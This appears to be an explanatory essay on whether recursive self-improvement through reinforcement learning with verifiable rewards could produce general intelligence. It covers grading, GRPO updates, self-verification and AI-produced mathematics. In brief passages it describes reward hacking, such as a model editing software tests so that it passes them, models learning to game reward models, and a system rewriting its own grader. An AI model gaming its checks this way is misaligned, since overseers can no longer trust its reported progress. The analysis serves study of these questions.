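# Recursive self-improvement through verifiable tasks: could stacking specialised skills lead to general intelligence?

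## The argument and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a better version of itself, which is then better at building the next one. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, usually as a way that machines might quickly become far more capable than humans. A newer form of the idea starts from an ordinary training method, in which an AI can get better at a task by practising it if a computer can mark its attempts. Some forecasters argue that if this works for enough tasks, the skills will add up to general intelligence. They count designing better AI among the tasks that a computer can mark, so AI would eventually drive its own improvement.

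### The terms

In this argument, self-improvement means that a system helps to produce a better version of itself and a grader decides what counts as better. A student does something similar when she writes her own flashcards and then takes a test to find out whether they helped.

Self-improvement becomes recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next gain. For example, a machine shop can use its lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe, then use the new lathe to cut even more accurate parts. A student learning French verbs from flashcards may improve every week, but her improvement isn't recursive if she doesn't also get better at studying.

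A task is verifiable if a program can score attempts at it automatically and reliably. Sudoku is an example, because a few lines of code can confirm that each row, column and box holds every digit once, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Writing a wedding speech is not verifiable in this sense, because the quality of a speech is a matter of opinion. The standard cases in AI are mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line and software that must pass a set of tests.

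A grader is anything that turns an attempt into a score. It can be the sudoku program, a driving examiner, a second AI model that marks the first one's work, or even the model that made the attempt. These graders are very different to train against. The sudoku program can mark a million grids overnight and always gives the same grid the same mark, while a driving examiner sees a handful of candidates a day and may favour the confident ones.

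A training environment combines a grader with everything else needed for practice. A flight simulator, for example, sets a task (landing in a crosswind), supplies the controls, fixes the starting height and weather, and measures how far from the centre line the wheels came down. An AI usually learns in such an environment by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When an automatic grader scores the attempts by checking their results, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

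### Good's machine and DeepMind's Go player

In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* traces present-day talk of superintelligence back to him. Good's reasoning assumes a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and the newer argument is an attempt to explain how anyone could build the first one.

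In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go without using any human games. Its neural network took in a board position and produced promising moves and an estimate of who would win. A search program used both to look ahead and pick a stronger move than the network would have picked alone. The system played both sides until the game ended, and the winner was decided by the rules of Go. Training then adjusted the network so that its output was closer to the moves the search had picked and the actual result, and the improved network played the next batch of games. After millions of games over a matter of days, AlphaGo Zero could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players, according to Scientific American.

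So a system can surpass human level in at least one domain through self-play against an exact score. The process was recursive in a small way, because a stronger network produced stronger games to learn from. But AlphaGo Zero did not change the learning procedure that DeepMind's engineers had written, and it could not play chess or design a Go program.

### A proposal from early 2023

One clear statement of the newer argument came in the online discussion that followed Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a podcast interview of February 20, 2023. Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, suggested that the critical threshold would come when an AI "can write the next AI". An anonymous engineer in the discussion replied that writing the next AI need not be particularly complex, and explained how to set it up as a task.

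The plan centred on a very large set of automatically scored tasks. People had to be able to attempt them too, so that models could be compared with humans. The tasks had to be hard enough that the average person would score far below full marks and even the top 1 per cent would fall short. Each task also needed too many variations for any model to memorise.

A weighted total over the bench would measure how general a system was. Much of the weight went to unfamiliar tasks and to tasks that draw on several fields or senses at once. A system that had learned 100 games and then played the 101st extremely well at the first try would earn far more than one that had only mastered the 100. In a more detailed example from the engineer, a system has handled fine wire in robotics tasks and has separately passed the exams of an electronics course. If it then builds a working circuit in a simulated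 world at the first attempt, it earns extra credit because it had never been trained on the whole task.

One of the engineer's computer-science tasks was to design an AI that would do well on a bench like this one. A short file would describe each candidate by listing its neural networks, memory modules, inputs and outputs and how they connected, so proposing a design would only mean filling in the file. Even a simple learning program could do this, though the engineer conceded that it would do it badly and that blind guessing would fail because there are too many possible designs. The most distinct of the high-scoring candidates would propose the next round, and the process would repeat. This would be expensive, because people would have to build the tasks and stock the framework with components from the research literature, and a single candidate might be larger than any model of the time.

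Critics first disputed the step from many skills to a general one. One wrote that if a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, were connected to a chess program and rewarded for winning, it would become very good at chess but score no better on the law-school admission test. A hundred games might do more, but teams had been trying to build general game-players for about a decade without great success. The engineer replied that the scoring rule dealt with this because it mostly rewarded generality, and that earlier teams had worked at too small a scale to be a fair test.

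The point about scale could at least be tested. The point about the scoring rule is weaker than it looks, because a rule that rewards generality will select a general design if the search finds one but doesn't make one easier to find. Neither side had an experiment that settled the matter.

The engineer was also inconsistent about how far skills spread. The engineer argued that a system trained on automatically graded tasks should not become usefully good at deception, because there is no automatic test for it. A computer scientist who made much of the opposing case objected that language models are good at many things nobody trained them to do, and that a system trained on a wide range of games might well be able to play some new ones. This objection is hard for the engineer to reject, because the whole plan requires practice on graded tasks to improve performance on unfamiliar ones, and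 it may also improve performance on unwelcome ones.

Other critics doubted that the tasks people most care about have a usable score. Reinforcement learning works for Go because a computer can play out a game quickly and see who won. Nobody has a program that can score a new fantasy novel against George R. R. Martin's, and one critic put open mathematical problems in the same class, arguing that no one can define a reward for them. The mathematical example has turned out to be a poor one, because a proof checker scores a proof of an open conjecture exactly as it scores a textbook exercise, and by late 2026 AI systems had settled several famous open problems with computer-checked proofs. Open problems do have a score, unlike novels, but they are hard to train on because the early attempts all fail and the scores don't show which attempt came closest.

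The engineer readily conceded the example of the novel, but argued that a machine that could handle industrial work, construction, driving, logistics and software could copy itself and go on improving, and that success at all of those can be measured objectively. Another participant described how software alone might supply the tasks. Existing code could be turned into many small problems, such as making a function faster or smaller, fixing a bug without breaking anything else, or deciding whether two functions always agree and finding a counterexample if they don't. Running times and existing tests would provide the scores. If a field of engineering could be turned into a game of this kind, the participant gave an 80 per cent chance of superhuman ability in that field, an 18 per cent chance of ability equal to the best people's and a 2 per cent chance of no change. The same person expected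 recursive self-improvement to make a new system only 1.5 to 5 times faster. These are one person's guesses, but they are consistent, since someone can accept most of the argument about skills and still expect little from the recursion.

The engineer also did not expect runaway improvement. Once a system earns full marks on every task, training can no longer improve it. The engineer compared this to an electronic amplifier, whose output rises only until it reaches the supply voltage. Improvement would stop at a "low superintelligence", smarter than people but not so much smarter that people would be like insects beside it. Hardware, a shortage of robots to act in the world, and the tasks themselves would limit it. People with finite understanding wrote the evaluators, so even a perfect score would fall well short of the ability needed to build, say, a particle accelerator the size of the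 solar system. The simulator could still add new objects automatically, such as chewing gum that a factory robot came across on the line, and later systems would have to cope with them. But the test of whether the part came out right would still be the one people wrote.

The computer scientist did not accept that this barrier would hold. Networks sometimes keep improving on new cases long after they stop making errors in training, an effect called grokking, so a system with perfect training scores could still get better at the old tasks. More importantly, human engineers routinely get past an exhausted benchmark by adding harder problems. A system as capable as a good engineer should be able to do the same, much as people improve at mathematics by inventing problems and solving them. The engineer denied that the system could do this and added that it would suggest nothing unless someone asked.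 The computer scientist answered that a system that could never do what people could do with another three to five years of research isn't even weakly superhuman.

The computer scientist seems right here, because it matters little for a forecast whether the system proposes a harder test unprompted or someone asks for one. But the computer scientist also assumes that the bench has already produced something as capable as a good engineer, which is what critics of the chess example doubted.

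### The four premises

Stripped of the details of the bench, the argument comes to this:

1. An automatic grade is enough for an AI to learn a task.
2. The grade need not come from people.
3. Skills that an AI learns in this way add up to generality.
4. Improving AI is itself a task of this kind.

The intended conclusion is that training on graded tasks leads to general intelligence and then beyond it, with people doing less and less of the work.

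Khoriaty states the first premise carefully in *Matthew Khoriaty's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts. Khoriaty suggests that reinforcement learning should be applicable to any task with a signal for success or failure, as long as the signal is not too noisy and the model sometimes succeeds. The last condition matters because a common training procedure compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and passes three times. The average is 3/8, or 0.375, so each pass counts for +0.625 and each fail for −0.375, and training moves the model towards attempts like the three that passed. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass.

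Some writers extend this premise to "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. But a higher score may not show that a model has learned the intended skill. In reward hacking, a model raises its score without doing what the score's designers wanted to measure, for example by editing software tests so that it passes them.

Khoriaty's example is an AI that writes posts and comments for the forum LessWrong and is rewarded with readers' upvotes. Nobody is assigned to grade the work, but the reward still comes from people. The second premise, that the grade need not come from people, can therefore mean several things. On the weakest reading, people write the tasks and the grader once, and the machine then does the grading, as with the rules of Go. The premise could also mean that an AI writes the tasks, the grader, or both. The strongest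 reading is intrinsic reward, a training score that comes from the model's own confidence or from its agreement with itself, with no outside check. A model gains nothing from grading its own answers if it cannot tell the good ones from the bad, so a lot depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much its answers improve when only those its grader accepts are kept.

An automatic grader may also depend on human judgement. In August 2024 Willison (2024) reproduced remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which answers human raters will like. Karpathy called such a model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for the real objective of solving the problem, and observed that a language model quickly learns to game it. He added that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated full reinforcement learning on a language model in an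 open domain at scale, because open-ended work has no equivalent of winning a game. He asked, for example, what the objective reward would be for summarising an article. Laboratories have since made RLVR a standard part of training in mathematics and code, but that does not answer his question, since nobody can run a summary against tests.

The third premise requires skills to spread in two ways that are easily confused. Transfer is improvement on tasks outside the training, as in the engineer's 101st game. Composition is combining learned skills to do a task that needs several of them together, as with the fine wire, the electronics course and the working circuit. A system could have either without the other. If it had little of either, training on more tasks would produce a jagged capability, far above people at some tasks and below them at others that look no harder. Whether the skills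 sit in one model or in a system of many specialists, the premise is about what the whole can do outside its training tasks.

On the fourth premise, the computer scientist noticed partway through the 2023 discussion that the two sides meant different things by "write the next AI". The engineer meant searching through possible designs for one that scores well on the bench. The computer scientist meant roughly anything that a smart human engineer in the field can do, including inventing a new test and running it. The search is verifiable almost by definition, though scoring each design may require a full training run. The wider job is the one that could plausibly sustain a long series of improvements, but it's much less clear that a computer can verify it. A defender of the argument can't use the search to show that the task is verifiable and then switch to the wider job to show that it is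 powerful.

Scientific American reports that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as genuine progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

The premises also need not come true in order. An AI could become very good at AI research while still being poor at much else, and then help to find whatever general ability it lacked. General ability would then come about through the fourth premise instead of the third. This could not happen in Good's argument, because his machine is general from the beginning.

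### Improving against a grader and changing the grader

Much of the 2023 disagreement about the low superintelligence concerns what stays fixed. In the simplest arrangement, people write the tasks and the grader, and the system improves against them, as AlphaGo Zero did. The great advantage is that anyone can say what "better" means and confirm that the system has improved. But once a system reliably gets the highest possible score, it can learn nothing more from those tasks, even if there is more to learn.

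A system can get past part of this ceiling without changing the grader, by writing harder tasks for it to mark. Mathematics is the clearest case. A proof checker applies the same few rules to every proof, and there are always more theorems to prove, so a model that sets itself new problems can keep receiving accurate marks for as long as it finds problems of the right difficulty. The engineer's amplifier is a poor analogy for this case, and a much better one where each task needs its own evaluator, as with the factory part, and the quality of the evaluator limits what a system can learn from the task.

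Changing the grader is a more serious step. If the student with the flashcards also rewrites the test, she may write a better one that reveals mistakes the old test missed, or one that suits what she already knows. Her marks will rise in both cases, so she needs a check outside the new test, such as a conversation with a French speaker, to tell which she has written. An AI that redesigns the benchmark for its successors has the same problem. Human researchers also replace their benchmarks often, but they have customers, rivals and failed products to correct them. When someone reports that a system has improved itself, it therefore helps to know whether the grader changed too and, if so, what outside evidence the new grader was checked against.

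### Strong and weak versions

The strong version of the argument applies to any task with any grader, including the model itself. A more guarded version, close to Khoriaty's wording, applies to any task that has a reliable automatic score and on which the model sometimes succeeds. The most modest version claims that the method works in mathematics, programming and a few neighbouring fields. Evidence for the modest version only weakly supports the strong one, because people chose those fields for the quality of their graders.

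How much a defender must show also depends on what "general" means. The engineer was content with a machine that can do a very large number of gradeable tasks, enough to run an industrial economy and copy itself. Such a machine might be possible under the guarded version of the argument, even if it never wrote a decent novel. Some researchers instead require a machine that could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. That is harder, since much paid work consists of judgement, persuasion and care, which no one can score automatically.

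*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with the human mind, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The definition requires both breadth and depth of ability. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of research. Each ability is assessed separately, because a system might pass a broad task by using a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. The list includes storing new memories as well as mathematics and reasoning, so a system could master every existing theorem-proving environment and still fall short if none of them required it to retain what it learned from one day to the next.

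For judging the four premises here, general intelligence means competence across the range of cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. Some writers would put nearly all the weight on the unfamiliar tasks. A person who buys a video game on the day it is released can usually learn to play it in a few minutes, although nobody has had that skill before. If generality is the ability to learn new skills like this, then no collection of trained skills amounts to it, however large. The third premise would then have to become a claim about learning, that practice on many graded tasks makes a system quicker to learn the next one, even when the next one has no grader.

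## Checking whether an automatic grade is enough to learn a task

RLVR trains a model by repeating one small adjustment, based on grades, many thousands of times. How that adjustment is calculated largely determines which tasks the model can learn from a grade alone.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a training set contains a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A short program compares the last line of each attempt with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Two attempts match, so the mean reward is 0.25.

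The training program then compares each reward with this mean, as in the earlier example of eight attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) names Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as one of the two usual methods. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, and the result is the attempt's advantage. Here the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433:

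- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The division gives rare successes extra weight. A passing attempt would have had an advantage of +2.65 if it were the only one of the eight to pass, but +0.38 if seven had passed.

Finally, the program changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make every word of the two correct attempts slightly more probable in its context and every word of the six wrong ones slightly less. Some versions add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model then attempts the next batch of problems.

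Every word in an attempt gets the same credit. If a correct attempt contains two mistakes that cancel out, the update makes both mistakes more likely. This usually does little harm over a long run, because mistakes lose more marks than they gain, but a single grade carries very little information about what the model did right.

### When every attempt fails

On hard problems, most groups of attempts contain no successes, so the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent. If it solves the problem 0.01 per cent of the time, the chance is 99.8 per cent. The trainer would need an average of about 100 attempts to see one success at the higher rate and about 10,000 at the lower. If the model never solves a problem, more attempts will not help.

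*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems just beyond a model's reach are the ones that most require new ways of reasoning, but they provide no training signal. Its method identifies those problems and gives the model guidance on them so that some attempts pass. A trainer can also start with easier versions of the problem or allow more attempts.

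All of these remedies add something to the grade, and so does the starting model. It has usually been trained on a large amount of human writing before RLVR begins, so it can occasionally solve many of the problems. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this start because one side won every game, so even a beginner's games showed which moves had done better, but a model working on a mathematics problem has no weaker opponent to beat.

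### A checklist for tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei set out verifier's law and listed five conditions that make a task easier to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the score can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five.

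Karpathy gave a shorter test in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Efficiency covers Wei's conditions about speed and scale, but Wei's list has no equivalent of a reset. Together, the two lists give six questions to ask about a task.

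| Condition | Formal proof | Software fix | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on what is good? | Yes, if the formal statement says what they meant | Mostly, though engineers may want different behaviour | No, investors back rival plans |
| Is a check fast? | Usually, but enormous proofs need a powerful machine | Yes, unless the tests are slow | No, results take years |
| Can many checks run at once? | Yes | Yes | No, each needs a real company |
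| Does the score track quality? | Very closely | Only as well as the tests cover the program | Poorly, because luck and the economy intervene |
| Can the score rank attempts? | No, a proof passes or fails | Partly, by tests passed or running time | Yes, by profit |
| Can the model start again? | Yes | Yes, from a copy of the old code | No, the first launch changes the market |

Profit ranks companies to the last penny, so the business plan does best on the one condition that the proof fails. But profit arrives too late and too rarely to train on. A laboratory could instead use a simulated market or ask another model to judge the plans. The model being trained would then get better at scoring well with the simulator or the judge, but its plans would not necessarily make money.

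People can often make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a programming exercise. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that anyone can check from those that a trainer can check only with such a key. A program can check an answer such as 204 only if someone has already solved the problem. Trainers can still use the key in RLVR, hoping that the model will also do well on problems without one. A problem that nobody has solved needs a grader that works without a key, such as a proof checker.

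As evidence for his law, Wei observes that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, and that nearly all of those popular benchmarks meet his first four conditions. That fits the law, but researchers also concentrate on tasks they can score easily. Wei half acknowledges this when he says that other benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Some of the progress may therefore come from attention and money, which a less verifiable task could also attract.

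### The case of factoring

Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, argues that a perfect check does not make a task learnable. Keles uses the example of factoring, which here means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor, in a practical time, the 600-digit products commonly used in encryption.

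Keles's explanation is that a wrong answer gives no indication of how wrong it is. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. Dividing it by 83 leaves a remainder of 1, which looks like a near miss, while dividing it by 88, right next to the true factor 89, leaves 9. A model that tried to reduce the remainder would therefore learn nothing useful. Keles proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit, because in games and programming a model can compare two imperfect attempts and learn from the difference.

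Wei's example of an ideal problem, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, has this property. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the best, can improve a packing a little at a time because every valid packing has a measurable size. Factoring meets Wei's other four conditions but not this one. Wei suggests that a trainer can get round a pass-or-fail score by averaging over many problems, but the average is still zero if the model fails all of them.

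Learning doesn't strictly require a score that ranks attempts, since a proof checker also only passes or fails them. Mathematicians can split a theorem into smaller claims and check each one, and a technique from one proof often works in another. Nobody knows a comparable way to split up the factoring of a large number, and practice on small numbers mostly teaches methods that are far too slow for large ones.

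Mathematicians have found factoring methods far faster than trying the possibilities, so Keles goes too far when he says that no known method is essentially better. A trainer could also change the task to writing a faster factoring program. The trainer can rank every working program by its running time, so this task allows gradual progress, although a fast enough program may not exist.

Verifier's law works as a guide to which tasks AI will learn first, but it can't show that AI will solve a particular unsolved task. Wei limited the law to tasks that are "possible to solve". Every number has a factorisation, so the phrase must mean something like "possible to solve with a method that an AI could find". If an AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender of the law can always say that the task was not possible in that sense.

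### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about what a model gains when training works. RLVR may only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or it may also create new abilities. Many of the experiments measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in many. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 10 per cent of the time before training, then solve one 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

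*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found much the same pattern on several mathematics benchmarks when it compared base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better when k was small, but once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models consistently caught up and overtook them. This suggests that training had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

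*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. This is a real risk when answers are short. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for instance, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23 per cent of the problems. When the measure also required correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models for every number of attempts. That weakens the case from short-answer tests, though someone must then grade the reasoning, which is much harder than comparing two numbers. The objection also applies less to proofs and long programs, which are almost impossible to get right by luck.

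Following individual problems through training can reveal gains that a comparison of totals hides. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training material. The total still fell because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of other problems. Restricting the updates to the hardest problems, on which the model had scored zero out of eight, raised the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. Ordinary training therefore seems to create some ability and destroy some.

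According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is already right, and the losses occur when the model gives the right answer less often than a wrong one. Those rarer right answers are valuable when a checker can pick them out of a large batch. A mathematician with a proof checker might reasonably prefer a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on many theorems to one that succeeds every time on fewer.

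There is also a theoretical argument that training on a model's own attempts cannot produce an output to which the model gave zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The practical limit is how many attempts a trainer can run. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of this limit depends on the model, the task and the length of training. ProRL, a long training project, kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but reached a plateau on others.

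Experiments with invented material give clearer evidence of new ability, because the researchers know what the model has seen. For *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote thousands of biographies of imaginary people and trained a small model to answer questions about them. Some questions required the model to combine a fact from memory with a fact in a supplied text. For example, it had to find the job of a new editor's business partner when the editor's name appeared only in the text.

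The researchers first trained one version of the model on worked answers to these combined questions. It scored 90 per cent on familiar kinds of question but only 18 per cent when a question involved a type of relationship it had never practised. Another version learned to recall facts and to read them from a text separately, and initially scored 35 and 24 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions, with a simple right-or-wrong reward, then produced large gains in the version that had learned the separate skills and almost none in the other. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR can build new lines of reasoning out of smaller tasks the model can already solve. These settings are artificial, but they show that reinforcement learning can build new skills from existing ones, and that this depends on what the model knew beforehand.

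Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence on whether training adds new reasoning abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), however, training changed the model's final outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible, since a model could learn new habits of reasoning without changing how it represents such errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it worked on hard competition problems. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests that training does add something new, though not much.

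On balance, standard RLVR mostly improves reliability and sometimes adds ability, especially when training keeps the model working on problems at the edge of its ability. Improved reliability is enough to support the first premise, because a model that goes from solving a problem once in 200 attempts to nine times in ten has learned to solve it in the ordinary sense. The dispute matters more for how far training can go, because if RLVR added no ability, the model would be limited by what it had absorbed from human writing.

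### Mathematics by late 2026

Most of these experiments used modest models and problems with known answers. In 2026, much stronger systems began to solve open problems. Many of their proofs come with code in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Epoch AI, a research group, requires Lean proofs in a benchmark of open problems because checking only the final answer can accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. A model also can't solve an open problem by remembering the result, although its solution may not contain a significant new idea.

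In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results with Lean proofs. A customer would have paid roughly $2,000 for the text the model generated to find all ten solutions.

A much larger effort followed the next month. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that this settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and a second model took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language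 models write in. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios.

OpenAI's researchers steered the search by asking separate groups of agents to prove or disprove the conjecture, and by moving in agents from other problems after a smaller group solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. They also passed the most useful ideas between groups, with the help of an AI tool, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that turned out to concern work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says it did not see their work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products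 had helped improve its models.

The proof is not a direct example of RLVR on a task, because nobody had solved the problem before and so no model could have practised it until it succeeded more often. The agents used abilities from earlier training, a lot of computing power and some human direction, and Lean confirmed the result at the end. The proof is strong evidence that skill on solved problems can carry over to a famous unsolved one within mathematics, but OpenAI does not say how much of that skill came from RLVR.

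On October 6 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much broader set of results, with 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so a little over 9 per cent led to a published result. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

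About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that such code does not always prove what a reader might assume. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not said otherwise.

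A complete Lean proof shows that the statement written in Lean is true, but that statement may not be the theorem people intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. An error that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. People have to read the statement to catch such an error, and this can take a lot of work. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

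None of this makes the progress doubtful. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are Lean experts who worry about the damage that hasty formalisation could do, but they write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems.

### How much of the first premise survives

The qualified version of the first premise, which requires a reliable score and occasional success, holds as long as attempts take little compute. If the model never succeeds at a task, someone must also supply hints, easier versions or component skills. In factoring, for example, a grader can check every answer perfectly, but a model may still have no successes to learn from. About nine in ten of the problems in OpenAI's October effort produced no published result.

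The mathematical results give less support to the second premise, that the grade need not come from people. Lean can check any number of proofs without human help, but people set the problems and still have to confirm that each formal statement has the intended meaning. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports that a project to translate existing research into Lean also requires human review.

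For the third premise, moving from solved problems to open ones is real transfer, but only within one field. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with tasks whose results can be checked. The fourth premise needs a separate test because Lean, which can confirm a theorem about fluids in hours, cannot confirm that a new training method will produce a better model.

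## Checking whether a model can grade its own work

The second premise, that the grade need not come from people, would be easiest to defend if a model could grade itself. Trainers would then need only questions, including ones nobody has answered. A model may be able to grade answers it can't reliably produce, because recognising a right answer can be easier than coming up with it. Someone who can't recall an actor's name, for example, may still pick it out of a list.

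### What a grader adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into something researchers can measure, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that grades them. J is the average true score, as an answer key would give it. The grade g gives an answer is u_g, and w turns that grade into a weight, which in the simplest case is 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. Then f[w(u_g)] is the set of f's answers that remain after filtering, and the gap is how much better they are on average than the full set. When f and g are the same model, the gap is what the model could gain by learning from the answers it keeps.

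Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. Its grader passes all 40 right answers and 18 (30 per cent) of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 58 answers that pass, 69 per cent are right, so the gap between their accuracy and that of the full set is 29 percentage points. If the model then learns to imitate those 58 answers perfectly, its accuracy rises from 40 to 69 per cent.

If the grader always passes the same kind of wrong answer, such as those with one particular algebra slip, only errors of that kind remain after the first round. The grader then passes everything in the second round, and accuracy stays at 69 per cent. If it instead passed a random 30 per cent of wrong answers each time, accuracy would rise to 88 per cent after the second round and 96 per cent after the third. How much a model can improve by grading itself therefore depends heavily on whether the grader repeats its mistakes.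 Repeated mistakes are likely when the same network writes and grades the answers, because whatever led it to make an error may also lead it to accept that error.

### Which models can check which answers

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of openly available models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every mathematics problem and then graded them, for instance by reasoning about an answer and giving it a mark out of ten. The smallest models solved a fair number of the problems but gained nothing under nearly every grading method.

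Song and colleagues calculated a relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room left for improvement. In the example above, the model gained 29 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is 0.48. Among larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in initial training, at least with the more stable grading methods. The plain gap did not, presumably because a strong model makes fewer errors and they are harder to spot. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the grader and shrank with the strength of the model that wrote the answers.

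The gains were modest. For the largest Qwen-2 model, which has 72 billion parameters (weights), each of three grading methods added 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three added 3.7 points, so the methods seem to miss slightly different mistakes.

A task can also be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check, because the model has to apply the rules reliably. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which have simple rules, only the largest models gained from grading their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own grades raised this to 25.8 per cent. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing.

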